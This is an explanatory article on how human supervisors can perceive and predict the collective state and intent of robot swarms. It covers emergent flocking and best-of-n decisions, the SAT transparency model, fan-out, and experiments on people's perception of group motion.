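# How Robot Swarms Can Show Human Supervisors Their Collective State and Intent

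## What is a robot swarm, and what does its supervisor need to know?

A robot swarm is a large group of robots that each follow local rules, reacting to their own condition, their immediate surroundings and the neighbours they can sense or hear from. These reactions produce patterns across the whole group, such as a hundred robots turning together, gathering at one spot or spreading through a building. Engineers call such a pattern emergent behaviour because it comes out of the local interactions, and no single robot plans it, represents it or has it in its program. They borrowed the approach from bird flocks, fish schools and insect colonies. Kolling, Walker and colleagues explained in *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (2015) that the approach is attractive because the group keeps working when single robots fail and can grow without a redesign.

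Most swarms are meant to run on their own, but a person usually supervises them. The supervisor may notice that the robots' rules are failing, know something the robots cannot sense, or have to redirect them because the mission has changed. In each case, the supervisor needs to know what the swarm as a whole is doing, which no single robot can report.

Unlike a swarm, a robot team with an explicit plan has goals, roles and assignments stored on a computer somewhere. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes a warehouse where each robot broadcasts which package it intends to fetch, so that no two go for the same one. A screen could list those intentions. The paper calls this coordination, but it uses the same word for flying in formation and covering an area, which swarms also do. The difference is therefore whether a plan for the group exists anywhere,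 and a swarm has none.

### How local rules produce a group behaviour

Two models of animal groups underlie much of the field. Craig Reynolds wrote one in 1987 to animate flocks of birds. Each simulated bird avoids collisions with its neighbours, matches their velocity and moves toward their centre. The other, by Iain Couzin and colleagues, places three zones around each animal. The animal moves away from neighbours in the innermost zone (repulsion), turns to match the heading of those in the middle zone (alignment, which Couzin calls orientation) and moves toward those in the outer zone (attraction).

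With suitable settings, these rules produce flocking, in which the group travels together in a common direction. Couzin and colleagues obtained four distinct patterns by changing only the sizes of the zones. In *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker (2017) likens them to bees hovering over a nest, a group circling in a ring, a loose flock of birds and a tight school of fish. The pattern also depends on the robots' starting positions, so someone who had read a robot's entire program would still not know which of the four the group was in.

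A flock can also split into smaller groups when the pull between neighbours is weak. This happened in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (November 2026), a user experiment in which people steered a simulated swarm built on Reynolds's rules.

Gathering at one place, which roboticists call rendezvous, needs a simpler rule. In one version, each robot moves toward the centre of the smallest circle that encloses itself and the neighbours it can communicate with, but never so far that it breaks an existing radio link. When every robot repeats this, the swarm gathers at a point that nobody chose in advance. Mathematicians have proved that this works if the robots know where their neighbours are and there are no obstacles.

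In dispersion, robots instead move away from each other and from walls until the repulsion on each robot balances out and they all stop. Kolling and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 robots spread through an office environment this way and came to rest. Dispersion suits jobs such as monitoring a large area with many sensors.

### Swarms that travel and colonies that choose

All three behaviours belong to spatial swarms, whose robots position themselves relative to their neighbours and can move as one body. In a hub-based colony, the robots leave a base, explore separately and return to share what they found. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues point out in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency* (2020) that honeybees do both. A colony looking for a new home flies as a swarm, settles on a branch, uses scouts to choose a site, and then flies as a swarm again.

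A honeybee swarm's choice of nest site is the standard example of a best-of-n decision, in which members of a group recruit one another to pick the best of n options. A few hundred scouts inspect tree cavities. A scout that likes a site returns and performs a waggle dance, a run whose angle and length encode the site's direction and distance, and other scouts fly out to look. Scouts dance longer for better sites. Seeley and Buhrman (2001) tested this process on a nearly treeless island off Maine by offering swarms one roomy 40-litre nest box and four cramped but acceptable 15-litre ones. The swarms chose the roomy box in four of five trials. In the first trial, the swarm chose it even though scouts had found a cramped box nearly four hours earlier. Five trials are few, but the result fits what the same researchers saw of the dances.

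A bee swarm settles on a nest site when a quorum of scouts gathers there, even if other scouts still favor another site. Seeley, Visscher and Passino (2006), writing in *American Scientist*, found that the bees began preparing for flight once 15 or more were at one box at the same time, which implies about 150 visiting it overall. Given two equally good boxes, swarms took off while scouts were still dancing hard for both. When the researchers put five identical boxes side by side, so that the scouts spread out instead of gathering at one, takeoff came after 442 minutes on average instead of 196.

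In a robot swarm, a quorum is the share of robots that must back an option before the swarm treats the choice as made. Designers set this share, and it varies widely. The formal definition in *The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* requires a large majority behind one option. If the designer tolerates 10 per cent dissent, a swarm of 200 has decided when 180 robots agree. In the simulated task that Roundtree and colleagues used, 30 per cent was enough, so 60 robots out of 200 could commit the rest, and a supervisor who waited for a majority to form would be too late.

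*The Best-of-n Problem in Robot Swarms* also distinguishes an option's quality, which the robots measure, from its cost, which is the average time a robot takes to get one sample of that quality. The robots need not measure cost. They sample a nearby site more often than a distant one, and that alone can make support for the nearby site build up faster. The swarm then leans toward that site, although no robot has compared the distances.

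### What the supervisor can do

Kolling and colleagues sort commands to a swarm into four kinds. In the simplest, the supervisor switches the robots between built-in programs for flocking, rendezvous and dispersion. In the second, the supervisor sets a parameter, such as the preferred distance between neighbours. This changes each robot's reactions directly and the group's behaviour only indirectly, through the robots' interactions. In the third, the supervisor places a beacon, usually a virtual one, on the map. Robots near it change what they do while the others carry on, and the effect lasts as long as the beacon stays there. In the fourth, the supervisor steers a few robots as leaders and relies on their neighbours to follow, then the neighbours' neighbours. In a colony making a best-of-n decision, the supervisor can also back an option so that it gathers support sooner.

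In *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared two ways of controlling a swarm that searched for and collected objects. In their 2013 experiment, people either selected robots and gave them a behaviour, or placed beacons. Untrained people did better by selecting robots. Walker cautions that people who know the swarm well might not show the same gap.

Individual robots in a swarm typically have no address to which a central user could send an order. One reason is limited radio capacity. In Walker's example, 200 robots each report two coordinates, a heading and a speed, at 16 bits per number, so each screen refresh takes 12,800 bits. Many links could carry that easily, but a link to the deep ocean could not carry it several times a second, and 200 separate connections would crowd the available frequencies. The other reason is that swarm robots are designed to react to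 their neighbours. One robot alone could probably do little toward the mission, so an order to it is useful mainly if others follow it.

Giving up control of individual robots can reduce the supervisor's work. When a supervisor looks after independent robots one by one, the work grows in proportion to their number. If the robots handle collisions and spacing themselves, drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for 20 robots as for 200. This advantage shrinks once the supervisor has to split the swarm and send the parts to different places.

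The supervisor's job also depends on their distance from the swarm. Someone standing among the robots can see them directly and act on the ones nearby. In one system, the person gestures while wearing an orange glove, and the robots whose cameras detect it compare their observations and agree on what the gesture meant. Most research, however, concerns remote supervision, because swarms would often be most useful in places people cannot safely enter. A remote supervisor sees only what the communication link delivers and the display shows, which may be late and incomplete.

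### Where swarms stand in 2026

In 2015, Kolling and colleagues wrote that most swarms had not yet left laboratories and simulations. In 2017, Walker wrote that swarms usually had fewer than 100 robots, and complained that much research described as using swarms relied on a central planner or could not scale up.

Laboratory work has since become more varied. *ESSbots* (2026) explores small robots as a way to help teenagers connect with one another. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) uses a language model to break a long mission into subtasks, while people check the map labels, the breakdown and the final assignments. That system is closer to a planned team than to a swarm in the strict sense because it writes down its plan.

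Outside the laboratory, interest in swarms centres on drones. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) lists civil uses in disaster relief, search and rescue, and sorting mass casualties, and military uses in surveillance, reconnaissance and potentially coordinating strikes. The report mostly describes what swarms could do in these roles. STEADFAST, the Dutch research project behind it, is developing and testing swarms with human operators for both soldiers and first responders. Walker's complaint is worth remembering when news reports mention swarms, since a hundred drones that fly routes computed in advance are only a large fleet, and their operator can look up the plan.

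### Situation awareness and transparency

The main measure used in research on displays is situation awareness, a concept from the study of people who run complex systems. Mica Endsley described it in 1995 as perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what comes next. For example, a supervisor might perceive that the eastern edge of a swarm is thinning out, understand that the robots there are about to lose radio contact, and project that the swarm will break in two within a minute.

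Situation awareness is in the person's head. Transparency is a property of the interface: how far it lets a person grasp what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Chen, Procci and colleagues, working with the US Army Research Laboratory, connected the two in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), usually shortened to the SAT model. It sorts what an agent should show into three levels:

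- Level 1 covers the agent's present state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects, how likely they are to succeed, and how uncertain the projection is.

The levels do not have to build on one another. A supervisor in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. Chen and colleagues do not expect transparency to increase trust in every case; people who see more of an unreliable system should trust it less. Transparency can also add to the supervisor's workload because there is more information to read.

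Chen and colleagues had in mind an agent with goals and reasons to report, but a swarm keeps neither in any one place. It does have a collective state, consisting of its position, spread, heading, connectedness and division of opinion. In *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction*, Brown, Goodrich and colleagues propose that people fundamentally perceive this collective state, ahead of any single robot. The nearest thing a swarm has to a goal is its collective intent, the outcome its rules, commands and present state are driving it toward.

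### A search by 200 drones

Suppose that 200 drones are searching a flooded district of about two square kilometres for a roof where a rescue helicopter can land. The size of the swarm, the area and the 30 per cent quorum come from the simulated task of Roundtree and colleagues; the flood is invented. The drones fly out from a truck, score the roofs they find, and return to recruit others. Once 60 of them back the same roof, the whole swarm moves there to light it and keep watch. The supervisor sits several kilometres away and can change the swarm's behaviour or spacing, place a beacon, steer a few leaders or back a roof. The questions to answer are these:

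| SAT level | While the swarm is moving | While the swarm is choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Present state and goals | Where is it, how widely has it spread, and which way is it heading? Is it still one connected group? Which command is it following, and how old is this picture? | Which roofs have the drones found? How many drones back each one, and how many back none? |
| 2. Reasons | Did it slow down because of wind, an obstacle, failing drones or the last command? | Is a roof gaining support because it is good or because it is close to the truck? |
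| 3. Projected outcomes | Where will it be in a minute, and will it hold together? What would a new command do now, and what if it came later? | Which roof will reach 60 backers first, how soon, and how sure is that estimate? |

Suppose 50 drones back one roof, and the supervisor knows that a power line the drones cannot detect runs across it. The supervisor can act only until ten more drones commit. A display of the current count provides first-level information, but the supervisor also needs to know whether those ten drones will take five minutes or twenty seconds.

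## Why does transparency designed for a single agent fail for a swarm?

Designers of transparent interfaces usually assume that an agent has goals to display. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews the published schemes and reports general agreement that an AI system should show its goals, its plans if it has any, and its progress. The SAT model makes the same assumption. As Roundtree and colleagues point out, it draws partly on the Beliefs, Desires and Intentions framework, a way of building software agents in which the program stores a picture of the world, a set of goals and the goals it is currently pursuing. An interface can display those entries for a single agent, but a swarm of 200 robots runs 200 small programs and has no such entries for the group as a whole.

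Swarms are hard to supervise partly because of their large numbers, patchy information and slow responses, which would cause trouble in any system. Two other difficulties are specific to swarms. It is hard to predict what the group will do from the rule each robot follows, and no single unit holds the group's goal or reasons.

### The number of robots

If each of the 200 drones in the flood search had its own SAT panel and the supervisor could read a panel in two seconds, reading all of them would take almost seven minutes. By then, the first drones would have moved.

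Researchers who study people controlling several robots estimate the limit with a formula called fan-out:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long the supervisor needs to correct it. These times determine the fan-out, which is the number of robots one person can look after. If a robot can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the supervisor has time for three others while it runs, so the fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. Brown and colleagues add observation time, the time needed to see what a robot is doing, to the interaction time. If reading the panel takes 10 seconds, the fan-out drops to 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3, so a more detailed panel can reduce the fan-out.

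Kolling and colleagues treat fan-out as a special case of a wider scheme for describing how human effort grows with the number of robots, n. They borrowed the scheme from how computer scientists measure the growth of a program's running time. Looking after n independent robots one by one is O(n), meaning effort grows in proportion to n, while commanding a swarm that coordinates itself is O(1), meaning effort stays constant. Effort grows faster than n when robots depend on one another but cannot coordinate on their own, as when a person steers several robots pushing one box.

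If the screen has a panel for every robot, the amount a supervisor has to read may grow in proportion to the number of robots, even when one action can command the whole swarm. A fleet of 200 unconnected delivery robots would create the same burden, and a designer can reduce it by sorting, filtering or averaging the data.

In *Experiments with an Ecological Interface for Monitoring Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach (2006) found that separate displays did not work well even for two or three robots, so the number of robots is not the only difficulty. They had people control Sony AIBO robot dogs that were out of sight. In one task, the person drove one of two robots pushing a light bar across the floor, while the other robot tried to keep level with it. In the other, the person drove the leader of a triangle of three robots through a short course while the two followers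 kept their places.

The standard display showed the robots' camera images side by side. The new one, called the relation tool, drew each robot as a dot and joined the dots with lines. In the pushing task, a level line meant the robots were keeping pace with each other. In the formation task, a distorted triangle showed which robot was moving out of position and how badly.

In the pushing task, 19 people each tried three displays. They kept the robots better aligned with the relation tool than with the cameras alone, and did slightly better with the tool alone than with both. In the formation task, 25 people tried three displays on three courses. On the two easier courses, they finished faster with the relation tool and only the leader's camera than with the side-by-side cameras, and the followers lost track of the leader less often. On the hardest course, people did best with the relation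 tool and all the cameras. This combination reduced failures but did not make a significant difference to time. Kaminka and Elmaliach think people needed the followers' cameras on that course to see obstacles that the leader had already passed.

The experiments were large for the field, with about 100 hours according to the abstract and over 50 hours of people operating robots according to the account of the experiments. Most participants were computer science students. The robots were a team with a prescribed shape, so the tool could draw how far they had strayed from it, but a freely moving flock has no such shape to compare against. Still, even with two robots, people struggled to work out the relation between them from separate pictures. A 2020 comparison by Roundtree and colleagues also found that people supervising four colonies of 200 simulated drones performed better with an abstract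 display of each colony than with one that drew every drone. It used a different task and display, so it supports the general idea but does not replicate the 2006 experiment.

### From the robots' rule to the group's outcome

Complete information about each robot can be insufficient to predict what the group will do, as an example with three robots shows. Robots A, B and C have headings of 0, 30 and 120 degrees. Each robot repeatedly averages its own heading with those of the robots it can hear, then turns to the result.

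Suppose they are in a line with B in the middle, so that A and C can each hear only B. After one round, A points to 15 degrees, B to 50 and C to 75. After three rounds they point to about 40, 47 and 55, and they finally settle at about 47. Other links between the same three robots lead elsewhere:

| Who can hear whom | Where the robots settle |
|---|---|
| B in the middle of the line | about 47 degrees |
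| C in the middle | 60 degrees |
| A in the middle | about 43 degrees |
| All hear all | 50 degrees |
| A and B hear each other, C hears nobody | A and B at 15 degrees, C still at 120 |

The three robots report the same headings at the start of every row. All the reports are accurate, but they fit five different outcomes.

The result comes from the alignment rule that Brown and colleagues use to explain flocking. In their simplified version, robot i turns at a rate of

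k ÷ (nᵢ + 1) × the sum of (θⱼ − θᵢ) over the robots it can hear,

where θ is a heading, nᵢ is the number of robots that i can hear, and k sets how sharply it turns. If hearing is mutual and the links stay fixed, the sum of (nᵢ + 1) × θᵢ over all the robots never changes, because every pull of one robot on another has an equal pull in return. The final heading is therefore a weighted average in which each robot counts nᵢ + 1 times. With B in the middle, that gives (2 × 0 + 3 × 30 + 2 × 120) ÷ 7, or about 47. B counts for more simply because it is in the middle.

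Mathematicians have proved that robots following this rule agree on a heading if the links connect them all. The links also affect which heading they agree on. Each link joins two robots, and 200 drones have 19,900 possible pairs. Panels that describe robots one at a time can't show these links.

With a rule this simple, a designer could collect the links and have a computer calculate the outcome. Real swarms make the calculation harder. In Brown and colleagues' full model, the probability that a robot sees a neighbour falls with distance, to a quarter at four units apart, so the links keep changing. The robots also add their headings as arrows instead of averaging the numbers. If all three robots in the example heard one another, this method would turn them to 45 degrees instead of 50. Obstacles, repulsion and attraction complicate the motion further. Knowing the rule and every robot's heading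 therefore does not give the supervisor the forecast of the group they need.

### What goal, reasoning and projection can refer to

The SAT model's first level includes the agent's goal. A drone in the flood search could accurately report that it is keeping 20 metres from its neighbours, or that it is flying to a certain roof to score it. But two hundred such reports would not include the goal of finding a place for a helicopter to land, because only the people who wrote the rules and launched the drones had that goal.

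The second level, reasoning, is harder to locate in a swarm. A flocking robot turns because its neighbours turn, and they turn partly because it does. In the three-robot line, B first swings toward C's heading while C swings toward B's. Every movement has a cause, but no robot compared 47 degrees with the alternatives and chose it. An engineer with a full log could reconstruct why the group settled on that heading, but would have to compose the explanation, whereas an agent that plans can report the constraints it used.

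Longo warned in November 2026 that one layer of transparency may by itself fail to reveal distributed coordination or emergent behaviour. Longo also describes a "transparency fallacy", in which a dashboard meets a formal requirement to explain by showing confidence scores and the features behind a classification, but its operators still have no real means of checking or correcting the result. Confidence scores from 200 drones could easily have this effect. The supervisor would see how sure each drone was about its own measurement, but not why support was collecting at one roof.

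At the third level, projection, each robot can calculate its own next step. In the line with B in the middle, these steps are headings of 15, 50 and 75 degrees, but the group will settle on none of them. The robots' individual uncertainties also don't show how uncertain the group's heading is. Each robot may know its own heading exactly, while an observer who doesn't know how the robots are linked can say only that the group will settle somewhere between 43 and 60 degrees, provided it holds together.

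### Four candidates for collective intent

A designer could display the swarm's intent as the purpose for which people built or launched it. This purpose is easy to show and seldom changes, but it doesn't help the supervisor predict what will happen next, because it is the same whether the swarm is succeeding or failing.

The last command is equally easy to show, since the interface sent it, but it may not have reached every robot, and the swarm may not end up carrying it out. Brown and colleagues simulated a swarm circling in a ring and directed some of its robots toward a distant point for 200 seconds. When those robots responded by moving closer to the point, the ring stretched into a flock but usually went back to circling once the command ended. When they responded by turning to face the point, the group stayed a flock. A display of the last command would have shown the same destination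 in both cases.

Another candidate is the stable state that the swarm is approaching. Mathematicians call this an attractor, a state that a system moves toward when it is nearby and returns to after a small disturbance. Under Brown and colleagues' rules, the ring and the flock are both attractors, and the swarm's present arrangement and any outside influence determine which one it reaches. The attractor does predict behaviour, but identifying it requires a calculation that no robot performs. A stable state can also be unwanted, as when drones circle indefinitely over the wrong street.

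When a swarm is choosing among options, the option gaining support is the natural one to show as its intent. The group will probably go to a roof that its robots keep recruiting for, but an early lead can disappear, and it may only reflect how close the roof is. Support within a colony also doesn't always determine where that colony ends up. In the task that Roundtree and colleagues used, two of the four colonies could choose the same site. The colony that moved first got it, and the other returned to its old base, however strongly its robots had backed the site.

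These last two candidates best fit the meaning of collective intent, because they concern where the rules, commands and present state are taking the group. A growing count is then evidence about which stable state a swarm making a choice will reach. But the screen should still show the purpose and the last command. A supervisor usually needs to intervene when the likely outcome differs from what people wanted, as when 50 drones favor the roof with the power line across it. If the screen showed only the likely outcome, the supervisor would have to remember the wanted one.

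### What the supervisor can know about the group

A single robot's estimate of its position may be wrong, but it is stored in one memory, and an interface can show it with a margin of error. No robot in a swarm has an estimate of the group's spread or connections unless someone has designed a way to produce one. The interface has to assemble that estimate from whatever data reaches it. Kolling and colleagues describe a system of 112 robots in which the user's screen receives its data about the swarm through a gateway robot. Such a screen could look like a single agent's status panel while omitting every robot that had lost contact with the gateway. Longo argues that how designers combine sensor data largely determines whether an operator's interface can be transparent, and that building this in from the start is much easier than adding it later.

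A supervisor who can see only some of the robots can compensate by watching for longer. Brown and colleagues estimated that finding the heading of a 100-robot flock to within 5 degrees would take 0.2 seconds of data with 20 robots visible and 7.2 seconds with two. They call this a trade-off between span, the number of robots a person can observe or influence, and persistence, how long they do so. They propose this trade-off, along with their claim about collective state, as an invariant, a regularity that holds across many kinds of swarm.

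A supervisor can wait only so long, because the flock keeps moving and old readings become outdated. Waiting may also be tiring. Brown and colleagues asked people to steer several flocks at once. In one condition, people saw only two robots per flock, but the target headings drifted slowly. In another, they saw 20 and the targets drifted fast. People managed about the same number of flocks in both, yet they rated the two-robot condition as more demanding, with an average workload score of 286 against 254. Seeing fewer robots may not be the only cause, since people in that condition could also steer fewer of them directly.

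Supervisors of a single submarine or Mars rover also work with old and partial data, but in a swarm the missing data may include the links between robots. The three-robot example shows how much can depend on those links.

### How long the group takes to respond

Brown and colleagues also measured how fast people could turn a flock of 100 simulated robots. The eight people they tested could directly influence only some of the robots. When they could influence 40, the flock turned at about 3 degrees a second, and when they could influence 70, it turned at about 5. From these trials, Brown and colleagues estimated that a correction of just 5 degrees would take 11 seconds with 40 robots and 5 seconds with 70.

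A transparent display can still work for a system that responds slowly. A loaded ship takes minutes to respond to the helm, but the delay is fairly predictable, so its officers plan for it. A swarm's response time is harder to predict because it depends on how many robots receive the command and how the command spreads through their neighbours.

The delay also changes what a display of the present state means. If a single robot moves toward a different goal from the one on its panel, the supervisor has good reason to suspect a fault, but in a swarm the same mismatch may be a normal stage of settling. After one round of averaging, the three robots in the line still point in directions up to 60 degrees apart, and after three rounds the difference is down to about 15 degrees. A supervisor who saw only the state after the first round might send a correction and restart the process.

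The fan-out formula has a related weakness because it assumes that a robot does worse the longer it is left alone. It has no term for neglect benevolence, in which a swarm can do better if the supervisor lets it settle for a while before sending the next command.

### Treating the group as the agent

One response to these difficulties is to apply the single-agent principles to the swarm as a whole. The display would then show one position, one heading and one projected outcome, and the supervisor would have one thing to manage. Kolling and colleagues say that a supervisor can treat a swarm as a single entity much of the time.

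The most direct test of the idea is a 2016 experiment by Brown and colleagues, in which 33 people each looked after four flocks of 100 simulated robots. They saw one flock at a time and used buttons to switch between them. They had to keep each flock within 5 degrees of a drifting target heading, and a flock counted as managed if it stayed within that limit for at least half the session. Using fan-out with the flock as the unit, the researchers predicted that people would manage four, two, two and one flocks under four conditions. On average, people managed 2.93, 1.72, 1.48 and 0.51.

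The formula overestimated performance every time, and in the hardest condition people managed half a flock on average. But it correctly predicted which conditions would be easiest and hardest, and in the easiest one people kept almost 300 robots on course, which would be hard to explain if they had been attending to robots one by one. However, they had help from the screen, which showed a calculated heading for the flock with an uncertainty band, because people in pilot tests took too long to judge the direction precisely enough. The experiment therefore supports treating a flock as one unit when a computer has already summarised it. Brown and colleagues call their evidence for the perception of collective state mostly indirect, and ask whether the idea still holds when the robots have a goal beyond their own spatial arrangement.

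Frameworks written for swarms also keep much from single-agent work. *Transparency: Transitioning from Human-Machine Systems to Human-Swarm Systems* (Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams, 2019) maps the factors that affect transparency and the links between them. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) uses part of that map, with seven factors that affect transparency directly. Explainability, usability and performance have the most links to other factors. The rest are information, understanding, whether people can perceive the system (observable) and whether they can guide it (directable). A factor's number of links shows how central it is on the map, not how much it helps a supervisor.

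The map and its three accompanying design methods came out of research on people and machines in general. The methods are showing features such as status and feedback, following established design guidelines, and training the people and the system. All three still make sense for a swarm. The 2019 definition of transparency covers roles and interactions, which matter more in a group. But it also includes intent and reasoning processes, and a designer who adopts it still has to decide what those words refer to in a swarm.

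Making a swarm transparent may require changing the robots' algorithm as well as the display. When Roundtree and colleagues combined two algorithms with two displays in 2020, no combination gave the best transparency on every measure. They had found only six earlier evaluations of transparency for spatial swarms and one for colonies.

Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, criticize researchers for using transparency, interpretability and explainability loosely and sometimes as synonyms. They make transparency the overarching concept and place interpretability, explainability and predictability under it. Listing predictability separately is useful for swarms. In the three-robot example, a child could interpret the averaging rule and an engineer could explain the final heading afterwards, but a supervisor who did not know the links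 could not have predicted that heading. The architecture is a conceptual proposal, and experiments would have to test whether displays built on it help supervisors.

Treating the group as the agent works best for the first SAT level, because a connected flock has a centre, a spread and a heading. It can work for projection if a computer has good enough data to simulate the group. It helps least with reasoning, because no single part of the swarm weighed the options, and showing the swarm as one icon doesn't change that. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) extends the SAT model to transparency in both directions, so that the agent also has information about its human partner. This is also difficult with a swarm, because robots may receive a supervisor's broadcast at different times or not at all, and the group doesn't keep its information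 about what the supervisor wants in any one place.

According to an Australian Army Research Centre article on scaling up human-machine teams, designers should establish whether a swarm is one agent. The answer can change during a mission. Kolling and colleagues note that supervisors in complex scenarios commonly divide a swarm. If it is split into k parts that work independently, the supervisor's effort grows in proportion to k, and the ordinary fan-out formula applies again. If the parts keep interfering with one another, effort grows faster.

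A swarm can also split without anyone deciding it should, and the single icon can then be badly misleading. When A, B and C can all communicate, they settle on a heading of 50 degrees. When C loses contact, A and B fly at 15 degrees and C at 120. The average heading is still 50 degrees, so an icon that shows the average would not change.

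## How well can people read a swarm by watching it move?

The simplest display of a swarm draws every robot and leaves the supervisor to work out by eye what the group is doing. Someone watching robots A, B and C on this display would notice C flying off on its own, even though the average heading had not changed. How well the display works depends on what people can see in a crowd of moving dots.

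### How people see a moving group

People can follow only about three to five separate moving objects at once, according to *Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms*, Mobility Engineering Tech's summary of US Army research. They tend to see a larger number as a group and can quickly estimate the average size or direction of motion of its members, which psychologists call ensemble perception.

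*Collective expression* (St-Onge, Levillain and colleagues, 2019) explains that people see things as one structure when the things are close together and move at a similar speed in a similar direction. A flock that follows Reynolds's rules fits this description well. In the same study, 27 people with dance experience watched six small tabletop robots move in eight different ways. The viewers rated the group as less coherent when the robots tended to scatter instead of turning together. The distance between the robots made no significant difference.

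People's impression of a group's average is biased toward whatever is at the centre of their gaze, a known effect described in *The Impact of Recent Saccades & Timing on Ensemble Perception* (Manjunatha, Ortego and colleagues, 2026). A supervisor studying the eastern edge of a swarm may therefore get an impression of the whole swarm that is skewed toward the robots there.

Seiffert, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *Motion perception of biological swarms*, tested more directly than Brown and colleagues whether people perceive a group as a whole. Sixteen students memorised a short clip of a real school of 256 fish, drawn as white dots, and then had to pick it out from another clip while randomly moving dots replaced some of the fish. They still chose correctly three times out of four when 93 per cent of the dots were random. The researchers then shifted each fish's path by a random distance,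 which kept its route and speed but broke up the school. People could now tolerate only 82 per cent random dots, so they had evidently been using the fish's positions relative to one another. The 93 per cent figure probably overstates people's ability, though, because the random dots moved far more slowly than most of the fish.

In a second experiment, four experienced observers, some of whom had worked on the study, judged which way a pattern was moving. They tolerated 94 per cent noise for a rotating square, 88 per cent for the school and 86 per cent for scattered dots moving in a spiral. People are good at recognising a walking person from a dozen points of light on the joints, but a school lacks the fixed structure of a body. Seiffert and colleagues concluded that people have no special mechanism for seeing swarms and perceive them as an overall flow.

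### Recognising a behaviour

*Characterizing Human Perception of Emergent Swarm Behaviors* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) tested whether people could recognise the behaviours of robot swarms. The 72 participants, recruited online, watched videos of 2,048 simulated robots performing rendezvous, flocking or dispersion, and had up to 20 seconds to name the behaviour. In each video, some of the robots ignored their neighbours and moved at random. Walker's 2017 dissertation gives the details.

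Each behaviour first appeared with half the robots moving at random, a noise level of 50 per cent. After a correct answer, the noise in the next video of that behaviour rose halfway to 100 per cent, so consecutive correct answers raised it from 50 to 75 to 87.5 per cent. After a wrong answer, the noise fell halfway back to 50 per cent. Everyone saw each behaviour six times, along with six videos in which every robot moved at random, in shuffled order.

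The highest noise level at which people still gave the right answer averaged 85.38 per cent, which left only about 300 of the 2,048 robots following the rule. Rendezvous was significantly easier to recognise than flocking or dispersion, which did not differ significantly from each other. People who watched for longer recognised flocking at higher noise levels, probably because a flock needs time to agree on a direction, but viewing time explained only about 16 per cent of the variation between people. Viewing time had no such effect for dispersion, and its effect for rendezvous narrowly missed significance. Several participants said they let their eyes go out of focus and waited for a pattern to appear.

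People correctly identified videos with no behaviour significantly less often than videos of any of the three behaviours. The procedure probably exaggerates this gap, because a wrong answer about a behaviour made the next video of that behaviour easier, while the purely random videos never got easier. Participants had also learned that a pattern might be almost completely hidden, so it made sense to guess that there was one.

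But a supervisor is in much the same position. They have just told the swarm to flock, so they expect to see flocking and may go on seeing it after the robots have stopped coordinating. Partial failure may be even harder to notice. If people can recognise a flock when 85 per cent of its robots are wandering, recognising it is a poor guide to how many robots are still taking part. Walker did not ask people to estimate that number or to spot when coordination broke down, and both would be worth testing.

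For a flock, a computer can measure coordination directly. It treats each robot's heading as an arrow of length 1, adds the arrows and divides the length of the result by the number of robots. The answer is 1 if all 200 drones in the flood search point the same way, about 0.15 if 30 do and the rest point in random directions, and usually below 0.1 if all the headings are random. The measure has to suit the behaviour, because drones circling in a ring are coordinated but would also score close to 0.

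### Judging the centre and predicting the path

The direction robots point can distort people's judgement of where the centre of the group is. *Human perception and prediction of robot swarm motion* (2019) describes experiments in which groups of triangles stood for robots. When the triangles were still, people's estimates of the group's centre shifted toward the point the swarm seemed to be heading for if that point was inside the group, and away from it if it was outside. A supervisor watching a swarm head for a distant roof might therefore place its centre too far back.

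In the same research, people predicted where the centre of a moving group would be later. They did better when the path was a repeating wave than when it was a parabola, and better when the triangles moved as one unit than when they followed a leader.

*Characterizing Motion Prediction in Small Autonomous Swarms* (Alzihabi, Elkin-Frankston and colleagues, 2023) confirmed only some of this. Participants followed a group of triangles until it disappeared from view, then clicked to show where and when they thought it would be. This time, it made little difference whether the triangles moved in lockstep or followed a leader. The shape of the path still mattered. People's eyes followed the group most closely along an arc, while their clicks were less accurate in space for more complex paths. Designers should therefore be wary of using the 2019 result to choose how to control the robots.

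Participants tracked the group less well once it was hidden, and they underestimated time. If supervisors make the same error when a radio link drops, they may expect the swarm to arrive or settle sooner than it will, and send the next command too early.

These triangles followed paths that the experimenters had chosen, whereas a flock has to settle on its direction first. Recognising that a swarm is flocking is evidently much easier than predicting where it will go. In Walker's later comparison of displays, 26 people drew the area they thought a swarm would occupy at the end of a 30-second trial. For flocking, the overlap between drawings made in the first 15 seconds and the swarm's actual final area averaged only 25 per cent of the two areas combined.

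### Robots that move so that people can understand them

Designers can also make the robots' movements easier to read. Researchers call a movement legible if an observer can work out its purpose without a screen, light or sound to explain it. *Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems* (Capelli, Santos and Sabattini, 2024) divides a group's purpose into where the robots are going (the spatial goal) and how they are arranging themselves on the way (the coordination objective).

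In one study, 21 engineering students and researchers stood at normal eye height in a virtual room about the size of a tennis court and watched groups of 5 or 15 robots set off toward one of several coloured cubes. The participants named the right cube in 166 of 168 trials. Conditions were close to ideal, because the cubes were well separated and the robots travelled in straight lines, which the team had earlier found easiest to read. Even so, when the robots were spreading out to cover an area, people took about 14 seconds of a 60-second journey to answer correctly.

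In the second part, people also had to identify which of three coordination objectives a swarm was pursuing, after seeing an example of each. They were right in 86 of 126 trials (68 per cent), compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised consensus, another name for rendezvous, in 37 of 42 trials; coverage, in which the robots spread over an area according to its importance, in 28; and formation, in which the robots take up a set shape, in 21. They did better with 15 robots (50 of 63) than with 5 (36 of 63).

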